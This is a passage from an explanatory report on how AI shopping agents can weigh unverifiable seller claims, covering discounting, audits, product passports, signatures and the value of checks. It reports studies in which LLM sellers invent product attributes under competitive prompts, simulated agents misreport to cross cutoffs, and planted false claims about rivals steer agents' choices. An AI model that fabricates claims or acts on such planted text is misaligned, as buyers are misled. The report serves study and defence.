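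| Expected penalty | Total cost of a false claim | Non-compliant sellers who lie | Claims that are true | Value of a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 euros | 2.50 euros | 100% | 30% | 3.60 euros |
| 5 euros | 5.50 euros | 51% | 46% | 5.50 euros |
| 8 euros | 8.50 euros | 18% | 71% | 8.50 euros |
| 11.50 euros | 12 euros | 0% | 100% | 12 euros |

With a penalty of 2 euros, lying remains profitable even when everyone does it, because a claim worth 3.60 euros costs 2.50 to fake. The agent's discount is correct, so users don't overpay on average, but the claim no longer helps them find a better factory.

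The claim is also worth less than the 6 euros that compliance costs. A factory loses 2.40 euros a jacket by complying and would gain 1.10 by lying, so the honest 30% can survive only if their owners have other reasons to pay decent wages. Even with a penalty of 5 euros, honest factories lose 0.50 euros a jacket. They break even at a penalty of 5.50 euros, the same threshold as in the seller's basic choice between complying and lying. The discount protects the user's money, but compliance can become profitable only if lying costs more.

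### Why an agent might discount even more

An agent can sometimes do better by giving a claim less weight than Bayes' theorem implies. Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, study a decision-maker who sets a rule for using data that people can manipulate. The more weight the rule gives the data, the more people manipulate it and the less it reveals.

In their main model, each person has a true quality η and a gaming ability γ, and the decision-maker sees only the reported figure x:

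x = η + mβγ

Here m is how easy manipulation is, and β is the weight the decision-maker gives to x when estimating η. If β is 0, nobody manipulates. The decision-maker wants to minimize the average squared error of the estimate.

Frankel and Kartik give an example in which m is 1, and quality and gaming ability vary equally and are unrelated. A naive decision-maker gives the data a weight of 1. One who notices the manipulation and keeps re-estimating settles at 0.68, which is the best weight for the data that results from using it. But the best weight to announce in advance is 0.59. From their formula, the average squared error is 0.32 at a weight of 0.68 and 0.29 at 0.59.

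Lowering the weight slightly from 0.68 makes the estimate only a tiny bit worse, because 0.68 is the best weight for the existing data. But the lower weight also reduces manipulation noticeably, and the better data improve the estimate by more than the change in weight worsens it.

Frankel and Kartik also describe a yes-or-no version that fits the jacket claim. With a penalty of 2 euros, a false claim costs the seller 2.50 euros in total. An agent that follows Bayes' theorem credits a claim with 3.60 euros and silence with nothing, so every seller makes the claim. If the agent instead announces that it will credit a claim with 5.35 euros and silence with 2.85, lying no longer pays, because only the difference affects the ranking, and that difference of 2.50 euros is no more than a false claim costs. The non-compliant sellers then stay silent, every claim is true, and the average squared error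 falls by 37%.

This only works if the agent can commit to giving claims less than full credit. Once the bad factories stop making the claim, each remaining claim is worth the full 12 euros, so the agent has reason to credit it in full. If sellers expect that, those with bad factories will go back to lying. An assistant whose developer regularly retrains it on the latest data would tend to return to full credit, because each update would fit the weight to the sellers' current behavior. To prevent this, the operator would have to publish a rule and keep it even when the data seemed to justify more trust.

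Several other conditions have to hold:

- Sellers must respond to this particular agent. A large assistant can change what they write, but one shopper's custom agent can't, so it should simply use Bayes' theorem. Frankel and Kartik make the same point about a single bank among many, which would only put itself at a disadvantage by underusing credit data.
- Manipulation must hide the truth. If every seller exaggerated by the same known amount, the agent could subtract it. In the main model, the agent can't do so because some sellers are better at gaming than others. In the yes-or-no version, it can't because honest and dishonest sellers write the same thing.
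- Accuracy must be the main goal. The model takes each factory's conditions as given, and Frankel and Kartik note that the result could reverse if the decision-maker wants to encourage higher performance.

The last condition is a problem for value-driven agents. A premium of 2.50 euros is enough to identify the good factories but too small to get a new one to spend 6 euros on compliance. The extra discount therefore suits a shopper who wants to avoid bad factories better than one who hopes to improve them.

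Frankel and Kartik suggest that when data have several dimensions, the decision-maker should most reduce the weight on the dimensions that are easiest to manipulate. An agent would then discount a claim about wages more than a refrigerator's energy figure, which a laboratory can retest.

### Tests that factories can fake

In *Test Design under Falsification*, Perez-Richet and Skreta (2022) ask how to design a test when whoever is being tested can secretly falsify what goes into it, as Volkswagen did. Their answer depends on how quickly the cost of faking rises with the size of the lie.

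Suppose a user wants factories to pay at least a living wage, approval is worth 12 euros a jacket to a factory, and overstating wages on the payroll costs it 0.40 euros a jacket for each percentage point of the living wage. The test should then require reported wages 30% above a living wage. A factory paying less than a living wage would have to spend over 12 euros a jacket to fake that, so it won't try. A factory paying 10% above a living wage can fake the missing 20 points for 8 euros a jacket and still gain 4 euros. Perez-Richet and Skreta call this productive falsification, because the faking gets approval for a factory that meets the user's real standard.

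The method is accurate, but it makes decent factories cheat to pass. *Score-based mechanisms* (2024) points out that rules avoid this burden when nobody gains by falsifying.

If faking costs half as much and records can't plausibly show more than 30% above a living wage, no pass mark is high enough to deter faking. A factory paying 10% below a living wage could spend 8 euros to fake the highest plausible wage and come out 4 euros ahead. When factories are spread evenly between 30% below and 30% above a living wage, the best test approves such a factory one third of the time if it reports honestly. That chance is also worth 4 euros, so the factory has no reason to fake. A shopping agent could similarly give a factory 4 euros of credit for admitting that it pays 10% too little.

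When faking evidence costs a seller nothing, no test can tell the buyer anything. Writing a false sentence in a listing costs almost nothing, so a stricter standard helps only with evidence that costs more to fake as the lie grows. Perez-Richet and Skreta also show that a test can work better if the buyer can see how much the seller falsified, and that this helps most when faking is cheap.

Their model also offers a way around the commitment problem. They find that committing to the test works as well as committing to both the test and the purchase decision. An agent that can't bind itself to a rule could therefore rely on an outside certifier with a fixed test, provided the certifier wants what the user wants.

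### Four practical rules

Few agents will know enough to calculate the best rule exactly. They can instead use a simpler rule, such as discounting each claim according to its source, capping what unsupported claims can add, setting a hard minimum, or counting only verified attributes.

The next table applies them to three otherwise identical jackets in a market where nearly every seller claims decent labor conditions. Jacket A costs 79 euros and has only the seller's claim. Jacket B costs 80 euros, has the same claim, and has passed the audit with a 50% false-pass rate. Jacket C costs 76 euros and makes no claim, so the agent gives it no credit for labor conditions.

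| Rule | Score of A | Score of B | Score of C | Agent buys |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believe every claim | −67.00 | −68.00 | −76.00 | A |
| Discount by source | −75.40 | −74.61 | −76.00 | B |
| Discount, but cap unsupported claims at 2.40 euros | −76.60 | −74.61 | −76.00 | B |
| Require a claim, then buy the cheapest | −79.00 | −80.00 | Excluded | A |
| Require a 40% chance of compliance, then buy the cheapest | Excluded | −80.00 | Excluded | B |
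| Verified attributes only, with any audit as proof | −79.00 | −68.00 | −76.00 | B |
| Verified attributes only, with stricter proof | −79.00 | −80.00 | −76.00 | C |

Discounting by source uses the most information, but it requires an estimate of how often each kind of source is wrong. Sellers can also exploit it by stacking claims. If a user also valued emissions and repairability at 12 euros each, a seller could gain 3.60 euros of credit for each of three unsupported sentences.

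A cap on the total credit for unsupported claims prevents that. If the cap is slightly lower than the cost of lying, it also has the effect Frankel and Kartik describe, because false claims no longer pay, but the agent has to guess that cost. In the example, a cap of 5 euros would change nothing, since the agent already credits A with less.

Hard minimums suit users who would rather not buy at all than risk supporting forced labor. For them, a jacket with a 45% chance of decent working conditions isn't worth 45% as much as one certain to have them. But a minimum gives sellers close to it a strong reason to cheat. *Strategic Calibration in LLM Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) examined simulated agents that were just below a selection cutoff and could cross it by misreporting. With a plain cutoff, misreporting to cross it was the most profitable choice in every case. A penalty for inaccurate reports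 reduced that to 28% of cases, and combining such a penalty with audits and payments reduced it to zero. A minimum that depends only on the seller's words is the worst version, since any seller can meet it just by making the claim. In the table, it leads the agent to buy A.

Counting only verified attributes is simple and doesn't reward sellers for unsupported claims, but the result depends on what the agent accepts as verification. If the agent accepts any audit, it credits B with the full 12 euros for evidence worth 5.39. If it requires better proof than any jacket has, it ignores the user's values and buys the cheapest one.

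For most purchases, an agent can sensibly discount each claim according to its source and cap the total weight it gives to unsupported claims. It can add a hard minimum when the user asks for one and the available evidence is difficult for sellers to fake.

### Missing information

The examples gave silence no value because every compliant factory made the claim. But some compliant factories don't advertise their compliance. If 80% of compliant factories and half of noncompliant ones made the claim, it would be true 41% of the time and worth 4.88 euros. A silent factory would still have a 15% chance of being compliant, worth 1.76 euros. The claim would then add only the difference, 3.12 euros, to a jacket's ranking.

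The reason information is missing also matters. A seller that leaves a standard question about wages unanswered may have something to hide. But web pages for jackets from good and bad factories probably block AI agents about equally often. When a page is blocked, the likelihood ratio is therefore close to 1, and the agent should keep its starting estimate of 30%, worth 3.60 euros. It should not lower the estimate as it would if the seller had refused to answer.

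*Verification Required* (Mahmud, Bagdasarian and Zilberstein, 2026) tested how AI models handle omitted facts. One model described a used car, a job applicant or an insurance claim, and could lie or leave facts out. Another model could check a few of the facts and then had to estimate all of them. In the version with 12 facts, the five models tested estimated the omitted facts at only slightly below average. They drew much weaker conclusions from silence than the theory of unraveling predicts, though the game penalized senders for stating facts, which gave them an innocent reason to omit some.

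The checks also affected how much the senders lied. When the researchers removed all checks and made claims free, the sender in one pair of models invented and exaggerated far more. The receiver became more suspicious, but its estimates were still less accurate.

### Telling the user about the doubt

An agent that has calculated a 46% chance that the "ethically made" claim is true shouldn't tell the user that the jacket is ethically made. It should say who made the claim, what anyone has checked, and how likely the claim is to be true.

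Counts are easier to understand than percentages. CogBias cites research showing that counts reduce base-rate neglect in both people and language models. In the first example, the agent could say, "Of 13 jackets with this claim, probably about 6 come from factories with decent conditions." If the agent isn't sure of the false-pass rate, it should give a range. For rates between 14% and 65%, roughly 4 to 7 in 10 claims that pass an audit are true.

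The user should also know when the claim decides the purchase. The 80-euro jacket beat the 75-euro one by about 50 cents because of a claim that was more likely false than true. An agent could remove the claim from the score and, if its choice changes, ask the user before paying. *Preference Is Not Permission* (2026), which studies when agents should buy without asking, includes missing evidence, conflicting reviews and unrated sellers among its test conditions.

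### What honest sellers lose

Discounting hurts honest sellers who can't prove what they say. A factory owner who spends 6 euros on decent conditions but earns only 3.60 euros for saying so has a fair complaint. AI models can also reject too many claims. In Mahmud and colleagues' tests, GPT-5 mini rejected more claims than most of the other models, and about two fifths of the claims it rejected, weighted by importance, were true.

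If an agent believed every claim, honesty wouldn't be the better choice for sellers, because liars' earnings would rise as much as honest sellers' earnings. Honest sellers gain an advantage only if the agent rewards something they can get more easily than liars can.

A good audit makes false claims unprofitable while keeping true ones profitable. Suppose the agent credits a jacket with 12 euros only if it passes, ignoring the audit's cost, and that true claims pass 95% of the time and false claims 14%. A compliant factory then expects to earn 95% of 12 euros minus 6 euros in costs, or 5.40 euros. If a false claim costs 2.50 euros in total, a noncompliant factory would expect to earn 14% of 12 euros minus 2.50, a loss of 0.82 euros, so it doesn't make the claim. The claims that pass are then true, and the agent no longer needs to discount them. With these costs, any false-pass rate below about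 21% would have the same effect.

With a false-pass rate of 50%, a liar would make 3.50 euros if the agent gave a pass full credit. The agent would have to discount passes again, and if it credited each at 5.39 euros, a compliant factory would lose 0.88 euros a jacket. So honest sellers need the agent to distinguish strict audits from lenient ones. A pass from the strict audit is worth 5.33 euros more than an unsupported claim, which is credited at 3.60 euros, while a pass from the lenient audit is worth only 1.79 euros more. If the agent credited both passes equally, factories would have an incentive to choose the lenient auditor.

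Small factories may not be able to afford a strict audit, so discounting their claims remains unfair unless cheaper evidence is available. *Paying to Know* (2026) proposes a market in which agents buy verified product information for small sums, which could spread the cost of verification over many buyers.

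## What an agent can check, and when checking is worth the cost

An agent can look for evidence as well as discount a claim. Looking up a certificate number might cost almost nothing, while having someone interview workers away from the factory can cost thousands of euros. Most of what software can look up today shows who made a claim or whether a product is registered, but evidence about wages is harder to get.

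### Certificates and the EU energy-label database

Many certifiers run public databases that show who holds a certificate, what it covers and when it expires. A seller can print another company's certificate number but can't easily change the certifier's record, so an agent that looks up the certificate can catch forgeries and expired certificates. If the record gives the scope, the agent can also catch claims like the one for the Argos sofa bed, whose wood certificate seemed to cover the foam. The agent can't tell from the record whether a factory deceived the certifier.

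Some certifiers let programs search their records through an API. EPD International, for example, offers one for its database of environmental product declarations, which report a product's environmental impact over its life. According to *How do I get access to the API?*, developers create an account and ask the support team for a key. An assistant's operator can do this once for all its users, but an agent that comes across an unfamiliar certifier during a purchase probably can't wait for a key.

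EPREL, the EU's energy-label database, is already useful to agents. It covers more than 1.5 million products of about 30 types, from light bulbs to tires, according to the European Commission's *What is EPREL?*. Entries can include noise levels, water use and links to repair instructions and the cost of spare parts. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/994* (2024) provides for open public data that programs can retrieve, and Socket's *eprel-client* page describes experimental software for doing so.

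Before registering a product, a supplier must prove its identity and that it is established in the EU. The public site omits unverified suppliers' products from its search results. But the European Commission's *EPREL* page describes the performance figures and repair links as "provided by the manufacturer". Only the authorities can see the technical documents behind a label, according to the European Commission's *What do suppliers need to know?*.

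An agent can therefore catch a shop that advertises a class B refrigerator as class A, but not a manufacturer that registered the wrong class. An EPREL entry still deserves more trust than a listing, because the authorities know who submitted it and can retest the product. Competitors and consumers can also report a suspicious entry on the public site.

### Digital product passports in late 2026

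A digital product passport is a structured record about a product, which people can typically open by scanning a code. The EU is introducing passports one product group at a time, and as of December 2026 they aren't mandatory for any group. They become mandatory for batteries first, on February 18, 2027, according to the European Commission's *Batteries* page. The requirement covers batteries for electric cars, e-bikes, e-scooters and home storage, as well as industrial batteries.

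Most of the technical groundwork for digital product passports is finished. The Commission opened a central registry on July 20 (EU Retail Platform, *The Digital Product Passport Registry is now live*, 2026). In a Norwegian opinion piece, *Snart må industrien vise frem et eget pass* (2026), Abrosimov reports that the Commission approved six of the eight technical standards in July and that the rest came on September 16. Abrosimov argues that companies can no longer blame the rules for delays, and that very few are ready.

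An agent comparing e-bikes by their batteries' emissions won't find the figure in EU battery passports when they begin in February 2027. Companies must leave the carbon footprint blank at first, according to Arianee's *The 71 Data Points of the EU Battery Passport*. The Commission's guidance lists 71 pieces of information for the passports, some of them optional, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils guidance for new battery rules starting February 2027* (2026). Arianee counts 46 mandatory ones for electric cars and 49 for e-bikes and similar vehicles.

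Jackets will take longer. Textile companies do not have to register yet, according to the European Outdoor Group's *DPP Registry goes live + Implementing Act published*. Sourcemap's *Commission Hosts Info Session on EU DPP Implementation for Batteries* reports that iron and steel were next in the Commission's provisional timetable.

The clothing industry is still debating whether a product passport should describe a whole model, one production batch or a single item. The online retailers' association Ecommerce Europe wants "flexible granularity" (Singsit, 2026, *Ecommerce Europe urges flexible product passport rules for apparel brands*). Passports for whole models would probably cost less, but they could hide that one batch came from a subcontractor with worse conditions.

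The registry's rules also limit what a passport can prove. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1778* (2026) requires companies to verify their identity at least every three years. The Commission's software then checks that each passport has the required fields in the right format. Checking whether the contents are correct "remains a task for the market surveillance authorities", and the regulation states that passing the automatic checks doesn't prove compliance.

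The registry makes later changes to a passport easier to detect. A company can download a proof of registration that contains the time and a hash, a short code calculated from the passport's contents. Changing a figure in the passport changes the hash. If the seller shares this proof, an agent can tell whether the passport still matches the registered version, but not whether the original figure was true.

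Agents also won't see everything the authorities see. According to the battery maker ElevenEs, most information about each battery model will be public, but compliance test reports will go only to the authorities and official testing bodies. The Commission was due to decide by August 18 who else may see restricted data, such as information for repairers, but it was still consulting on a draft in the fall. The Norwegian Environment Agency's *EU-høring om tilgang til batteripass* (2026) gave November 16 as the deadline for comments.

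### What a signature proves

A digital signature links a statement to the holder of a secret key. The signer's software calculates the signature from the statement and the key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. If someone changes "one factory" to "all factories" in the signed statement, the check fails.

Signed credentials use digital signatures for attestations, which are statements by an identified party that a claim is true. An audit firm could sign "This factory passed its audit on March 3". An agent could then confirm almost instantly that the message came from the holder of the firm's key and that nobody had altered it. If the firm publishes a list of withdrawn credentials, the agent can check that too.

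A signature prevents impersonation and makes it harder for the signer to deny the statement later, which helps anyone who wants to hold the signer responsible. But it isn't evidence about wages, because it would be just as valid if the factory had shown the auditors false payroll records. A brand can also sign its own false claim at almost no cost.

AI models can miss this distinction. In *Standing, Not Truth*, Louck, Dvir and Stulman (2026) had an agent choose between two software packages. One publisher's description falsely said that the rival package was obsolete or no longer maintained. The agent chose that publisher's package in all 72 trials without a signature and in 69 of 72 with a valid one. In 36 replies, it cited the signature as a reason to believe the claim. Results varied widely between models. In a version without signatures, where the agent had to call an installation tool,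 GPT-5.5 never chose the package with the false description, while Claude Opus 5 chose it in 43 of 72 trials.

Louck and colleagues propose that agents check whether a speaker has standing, meaning that it is entitled to make a claim about that subject. If s is the speaker, u the party the claim is about and p the kind of claim, the rule is:

admit the claim if s = u, or if s has recognized authority over p

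The agent doesn't need to know whether the claim is true. Applied to jackets, the rule gives these results:

| Speaker | Claim | Admit it? |
|---|---|---|
| Brand A | "Our sewers earn a living wage" | Yes, because it is about brand A |
| Brand A | "Brand B's certificate has expired" | No |
| Brand B's certifier | "Brand B's certificate has expired" | Yes, because the certifier has authority over its certificates |

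Louck and colleagues' rule deliberately lets sellers make claims about themselves, so it stops brand A from spreading false claims about a competitor but not about its own factory. For credence attributes, an agent could go further and disregard the seller's claims about itself, accepting "certified" only from the certifier.

The agent's software also has to enforce the rule, because telling the model who wrote a description isn't enough. When the researchers labeled each description as its publisher's statement, the false claim still succeeded in all 72 trials. Adding a warning that nobody had verified the descriptions reduced the successes to 51. Deleting the sentence that made the claim reduced them to zero, though the deletions also changed 2.6% of choices between honest listings.

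Claims that an agent can't check seem especially persuasive. In Louck and colleagues' shopping tests, false claims that disputed the meaning of a visible star rating changed 4 of one model's 59 choices. In scenarios from an earlier study, false claims that a cheaper product had been discontinued, which nothing in the listings could confirm or refute, changed 39 of the same model's 75 choices. A claim about factory wages is similarly hard to refute from a listing.

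### Evidence from outside the listing

The next table lists other evidence an agent might use. Its entries on cost and access are general because both vary by country and provider.

| Evidence | What it can show | How the result can mislead | Main cost | Can an agent use it today? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratory test | Fiber content, some chemicals | The seller supplies a special sample | Laboratory fee | If someone publishes the result |
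| Isotope test | The region where cotton grew | A special sample, or a blend of cottons | Laboratory fee and reference samples | Rarely |
| Satellite images | A building's size, cleared forest nearby | The seller gives another factory's address | Free if coarse, paid if sharp | Yes |
| Teardown | How hard a part is to reach | Software later blocks the repair | A product and a technician's time | For popular devices |
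| Import records | Which supplier shipped to which importer | A middleman's name hides the factory | Often a subscription | In some countries |
| Court records | Accusations and rulings | Private settlements leave gaps | Free or a small fee | In some countries |
| Workers' reports | Hours, pay, threats | Managers coach workers, or a rival invents complaints | Interviewers' time | Mostly through published reports |

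Of these, only court records and workers' reports bear directly on wages, but the others can still expose a related lie. For example, a laboratory can compare the isotopes in a jacket's cotton with those in samples from known regions. Isotopes are variants of a chemical element, and their proportions in cotton depend partly on the water and soil where it grew. If a seller claims that its cotton is American and the test suggests it grew elsewhere, the agent has reason to doubt the seller's other claims. Buying the product anonymously, as in Energy Star's retests, prevents the seller from supplying a special sample for the test.

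Free images from the EU's Sentinel-2 satellites show details down to about 10 meters. A factory 100 meters long is about 10 pixels long in these images, which is enough to suggest that a building stands at the stated address but not to show what happens inside. Import records can help show whether a brand's shipments come from the factory it names. If they come from another, the brand may have an undisclosed subcontractor. In the United States, data companies sell records of sea freight, but importers can ask customs to keep their names confidential, and many other countries don't publish such records.

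A lawsuit in court records contains accusations that a court may not have ruled on. The High Court, for example, has yet to decide the claims about V.K. Garment. A search that finds no lawsuits isn't reassuring if workers can't afford a lawyer or fear losing their jobs for suing.

Workers know the most about their pay and hours. A union or a hotline could answer an agent's questions by publishing figures for each factory, such as the share of workers who report unpaid overtime. Each figure would have to combine enough answers to keep managers from identifying any individual worker. The hotline would also need to confirm that callers work at the factory, or a competitor could flood it with false complaints.

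### Language models as claim checkers

Once an agent has documents, it still has to compare them with the claim. *EmeraldMind* (Kaoukis, Koufopoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that does this for greenwashing. The system searches 37 corporate sustainability reports for facts about the company, then answers "greenwashing" or "not greenwashing", or abstains if it can't tell.

EmeraldMind was tested on two sets of claims. One had 51 real claims that outsiders such as regulators and news organizations had already assessed. The other had 620 claims that a language model wrote from news articles and then labeled. The table compares the best version of EmeraldMind with the same language model working from memory. Both were given a few examples first.

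| Claims | System | Share of claims it answered | Accuracy when it answered | Correct answers as a share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 51 real claims | Model alone | 31% | 100% | 31% |
| 51 real claims | EmeraldMind | 76% | 92% | 71% |
| 620 generated claims | Model alone | 20% | 94% | 18% |
| 620 generated claims | EmeraldMind | 75% | 84% | 63% |

The model alone was more accurate because it answered far fewer questions. On the larger set it gave 121 answers, 7 of them wrong, while EmeraldMind gave 463, with 75 wrong. EmeraldMind produced 274 more correct answers and 68 more errors. Whether that is an improvement depends on how harmful an error is. When the system abstains, a shopping agent can keep its earlier estimate instead of treating the claim as false.

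Since a language model labeled the larger set, some of the "correct" answers may be wrong. The evidence came from the companies' own reports, so EmeraldMind can detect when an advertisement contradicts a company's emissions figures, but not when both contain the same false number.

Persuasive writing can also affect a model's judgment. *Judging It, Washing It* (Chuang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o-mini to score emissions targets and progress that 1,416 European companies had reported to CDP, a nonprofit that collects climate disclosures. CDP had placed 147 of them on its A List of leaders. The researchers then picked 100 companies that weren't on the list and had the same model rewrite their answers to sound greener.

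| Version | Average rating, from 1 to 5 | Average score in paired comparisons, from 0 to 100 | Gap to A List ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 2.96 | 48.2 | 0.17 |
| Rewritten without invented results, at the same length | 3.20 | 50.8 | 0.11 |
| Rewritten without invented results, at any length | 3.52 | 58.7 | 0.03 |
| Rewritten freely | 3.59 | 61.8 | 0.02 |

The last column shows how far apart the two groups' ratings were, where 0 means identical distributions. An average gain of about half a point made ordinary companies look much like the leaders. One company's answer gave only a plan to use 25% less refrigeration gas, and the free rewrite added that the company had already achieved a 10% reduction.

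The model sometimes invented results even when told not to, so the second and third rows don't isolate the effect of style. Chuang and colleagues consider the judge fairly robust when the facts stay roughly the same, especially when it compares answers in pairs. They tested only one model, from 2024, and A List membership is a rough measure of how good these particular answers were. Still, a shopping agent ranks products against each other, so a small gain from better writing could change which jacket it buys.

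To reduce this risk, an agent could extract facts such as the factory's name, the wage, the date and the source from each listing before comparing the listings. Adjectives would then have less influence, but this step would not catch an invented wage.

### What a check is worth

A check is valuable only if it could change what the agent buys. In the earlier market, for example, 45.8% of claims are true and the user values decent labor at 12 euros. The jacket with the claim costs 8 euros more than an otherwise identical jacket that gets no credit for labor conditions.

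Without a check, the claim is worth 5.50 euros, which is less than the 8-euro premium, so the agent buys the plain jacket. A perfect check would find the claim true 45.8% of the time, and the user would then gain 12 − 8 = 4 euros by buying the jacket with the claim. The check is therefore worth up to 0.458 × 4 = 1.83 euros.

In general, let q be the probability that the claim is true, v its value if true and m the premium. A perfect check is worth:

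- q(v − m) if the agent would otherwise reject the claim, because the check can reveal a good purchase
- (1 − q)m if the agent would otherwise pay the premium, because the check can prevent a bad one

| Premium | Choice without a check | Value of a perfect check |
|---|---|---|
| 2 euros | Pay the premium | 1.08 euros |
| 5 euros | Pay the premium | 2.71 euros |
| 8 euros | Buy the plain jacket | 1.83 euros |
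| 11 euros | Buy the plain jacket | 0.46 euros |

Checking a claim is most valuable when the choice is close, which here is at a premium of 5.50 euros. It is less valuable when the premium is very small, because a mistake costs the user little, and when the premium is near 12 euros, because even a true claim is barely worth paying for.

Imperfect checks are worth less than perfect ones. The strict audit from the earlier example passes 95% of true claims and 14% of false ones. Out of 100 claims, about 44 are true and pass, and about 8 are false and pass. At the 8-euro premium, the user gains 4 euros on each true claim that passes and loses 8 on each false one, which averages 1.14 euros per claim checked. If an audit passes half of the false claims, the losses exceed the gains, so the agent should buy the plain jacket even after a pass, and the audit is worth nothing to this buyer at any price.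 At this premium, the same is true whenever the false-pass rate is above about 40%.

### Sharing the cost of a test

Few tests cost less than 1.83 euros, but many buyers can share the cost of one. If a 500-euro test could settle the claim for 1,000 buyers in the same position, each would pay 0.50 euros and gain a net 1.33 euros on average. The test would break even with 273 buyers. A 20,000-euro set of interviews with workers would need almost 11,000.

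Each buyer would rather let the others pay, which economists call the free-rider problem. If the test result is public, buyers who contribute gain 1.33 euros each on average, while those who don't contribute gain 1.83 euros. If everyone waits for someone else to pay, nobody runs the test, although it would be worth 1,830 euros to the group.

An assistant with enough users could pay for tests out of its subscription fees, but it might keep the results secret so that rivals couldn't use them. If ten assistants each bought the same 500-euro test, they would spend 5,000 euros to learn one fact. They could instead pay into a common fund in proportion to their sales. Or each could pledge a share, with the test going ahead only if the pledges cover the cost. An assistant then has a reason to contribute if it thinks its pledge could decide whether the test happens.

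Testing a random sample also saves money. Checking 200 sellers at 500 euros each would cost 100,000 euros, while checking 20 of them would cost 10,000. If 9 of the 20 claims were true, the agent could estimate that 45% of all the claims were true, though the real share could plausibly be anywhere from 26% to 66%. The agent could then use this estimate as the starting probability for sellers that nobody has tested.

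The sample has to be random, because testing only suspicious sellers would find more false claims per euro but make them look more common than they are. Random selection also keeps sellers from knowing whose product the tester will buy. How much that deters false claims depends on what happens to a seller found to have made one.

Some laboratory tests can be run on a mixture of samples from several products, though claims about wages can't be checked this way. A laboratory looking for a banned chemical in jackets can test ten at a time and retest them separately only when the mixture is positive. If 5% of jackets contain the chemical, checking ten takes about five tests on average instead of ten, provided the method can still detect the diluted chemical. If about half contain it, nearly every mixture is positive and testing the mixture first wastes money.

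### A market in verified information

*Paying to Know* proposes a market in which agents would buy evidence one fact at a time, using payment systems that can handle fractions of a cent. Sellers would give away basic information and charge for the rest. Laboratories, data companies and reviewers could sell evidence too.

In its first example, an agent looks for a reliable used car for less than £9,000. It pays the seller £0.25 for a summary of the service history and £1.50 for a fuller set of records. It then buys checks for theft and unpaid loans from other companies. It puts down about £20 toward an independent inspection only if the car still looks good. For a replacement engine belt costing £15 to £35, the agent spends only a few pence, including £0.03 for a report on the supplier's returns and disputes. The prices are illustrative.

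The agent buys whichever fact offers the most value for its price. It stops when the next fact is worth less than it costs, or less than the trouble of asking the user a question. The same approach works for the jacket. Suppose a certificate lookup costs 0.05 euros and exposes 40% of false claims. Running it first would rule out about 22 of every 100 claims. The agent could skip the 0.50-euro test for those, saving an average of 0.11 euros per claim on testing.

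Charging for each answer reduces free riding, because buyers can't see the evidence without paying. But an agent that has bought an answer could share it with other buyers, and the seller might then raise the price or stop offering the answer.

A wage record that the brand sells for 0.05 euros is still a seller-reported attribute, and paying for it doesn't make it true. Under the proposal, reviewers would lose reputation when outcomes contradict them. That could work for used cars, but not for credence attributes such as wages, which buyers can't verify even after the purchase.

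*Paying to Know* describes a vision, not a working system, and calls its predictions about competition hypotheses. It acknowledges that sellers and reviewers might collude, people could create fake reviewers, and sellers could withhold unfavorable evidence. Nobody has yet shown that the incentives would work. Buying information would also reveal what the user cares about. For example, a seller who sees an agent pay for wage data could guess that the user would accept a higher price.

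### The burden on small sellers

Demanding proof can favor large companies, because the cost of an audit doesn't rise in proportion to sales. Suppose an audit costs 2,000 euros a year, decent conditions add 6 euros to the cost of each jacket, and a pass is worth the 8.93 euros calculated earlier for an audit with a 14% false-pass rate.

| Jackets sold per year | Audit cost per jacket | Gain from complying and passing |
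|---|---|---|
| 500 | 4.00 euros | −1.07 euros |
| 50,000 | 0.04 euros | 2.89 euros |

A seller with the same working conditions needs to sell about 680 jackets a year to break even. *Paying to Know* warns that the data market it proposes could entrench companies that can afford to prove their claims. The European Commission also acknowledges that some small and medium-sized businesses may find EPREL registration complicated.

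Lawmakers sometimes respond with exemptions. In October, the European Parliament backed one that would free small and micro-businesses until 2035 from appointing a representative in every EU country where their packaging ends up, according to Packaging Europe's *EU Parliament votes to exempt small businesses from representative rules until 2035* (2026). Exemptions work for paperwork, but excusing a small brand from proving a wage claim gives the agent no more reason to believe the claim.

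Sharing the cost is more promising. Four small brands that use the same factory could pay for one audit together. A common fund could also test small sellers at random and charge them nothing. Testing one in ten each year at 500 euros a test would cost an average of 50 euros per seller annually. Buyers' agents would have to finance the fund, since a brand with 200 customers can't attract the 273 needed to pay for its own test.

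Agents can also consider the seller's size when an audit is missing. Suppose 90% of large sellers with decent conditions have an audit, compared with 40% of large sellers without decent conditions. Among small sellers, the shares are 10% and 5%, because few can afford an audit. If an agent starts with a 30% probability that a seller has decent conditions, a missing audit lowers it to 7% for a large seller but only to 29% for a small one.

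The adjustment avoids an unfair penalty, but the small seller still needs affordable proof to earn back what it spends on decent conditions. A large company could also exploit the leniency by selling through many small shops, so an agent would have to check who owns them.

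## Penalties, deposits and liability for false claims

### AI sellers that invent product features

A shop's listing can contain a false claim even if the owner never meant to lie, because a language model may have written the listing. In *Paying for Honesty Without Knowing the Truth*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had four models write listings for products from real brand catalogs. Each model received its rivals' listings and some of its own product's true attributes, and it could add other attributes. They counted an added attribute as invented if the full catalog record didn't support it.

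Fabrication rates ranged from 63% to 80% when the prompt included competitive pressure, despite an instruction to list only genuine attributes. The paper formally defines this rate as the share of added attributes that the record doesn't support, but its abstract describes the result as inventing attributes in most listings.

Rewording the honesty instruction didn't reliably help. Yang and colleagues tried six versions, including a strict rule, an ethical appeal and a checklist. When the prompt also told the models to beat their competitors, the rates stayed between 43% and 93%, down from 82% to 99% without any honesty instruction. The lowest rates came from GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash after a warning that false claims would lead to complaints and a penalty.

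One of these prompts stated that beating competitors was the model's only objective, and another told it to ignore generic disclaimers, which a model could take to include the honesty instruction. The fabrication rates therefore apply to models instructed to win. Fabrication was negligible when a product had no close rivals. All four models date from 2025 or earlier.

When AI buyers chose between an honest listing and the same listing with one invented feature, they picked the false one at least 80% of the time.

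### A rating penalty based on complaints

Yang and colleagues designed a penalty for marketplaces that can't check whether a claim is true and see only buyers' complaints. It works in four steps:

1. The marketplace measures the share of a seller's sales that lead to complaints. Some come from misled buyers, others from satisfied buyers who complain by mistake.
2. It forgives complaints up to a tolerance. In the simulation, 5% of satisfied buyers complain by mistake, and the tolerance is half as much again, or 7.5%.
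3. It lowers the seller's rating for complaints above the tolerance, and does so more severely if the rating is high.
4. The lower rating reduces the seller's later sales, but the rating gradually recovers if complaints stop.

The formula for the penalty is:

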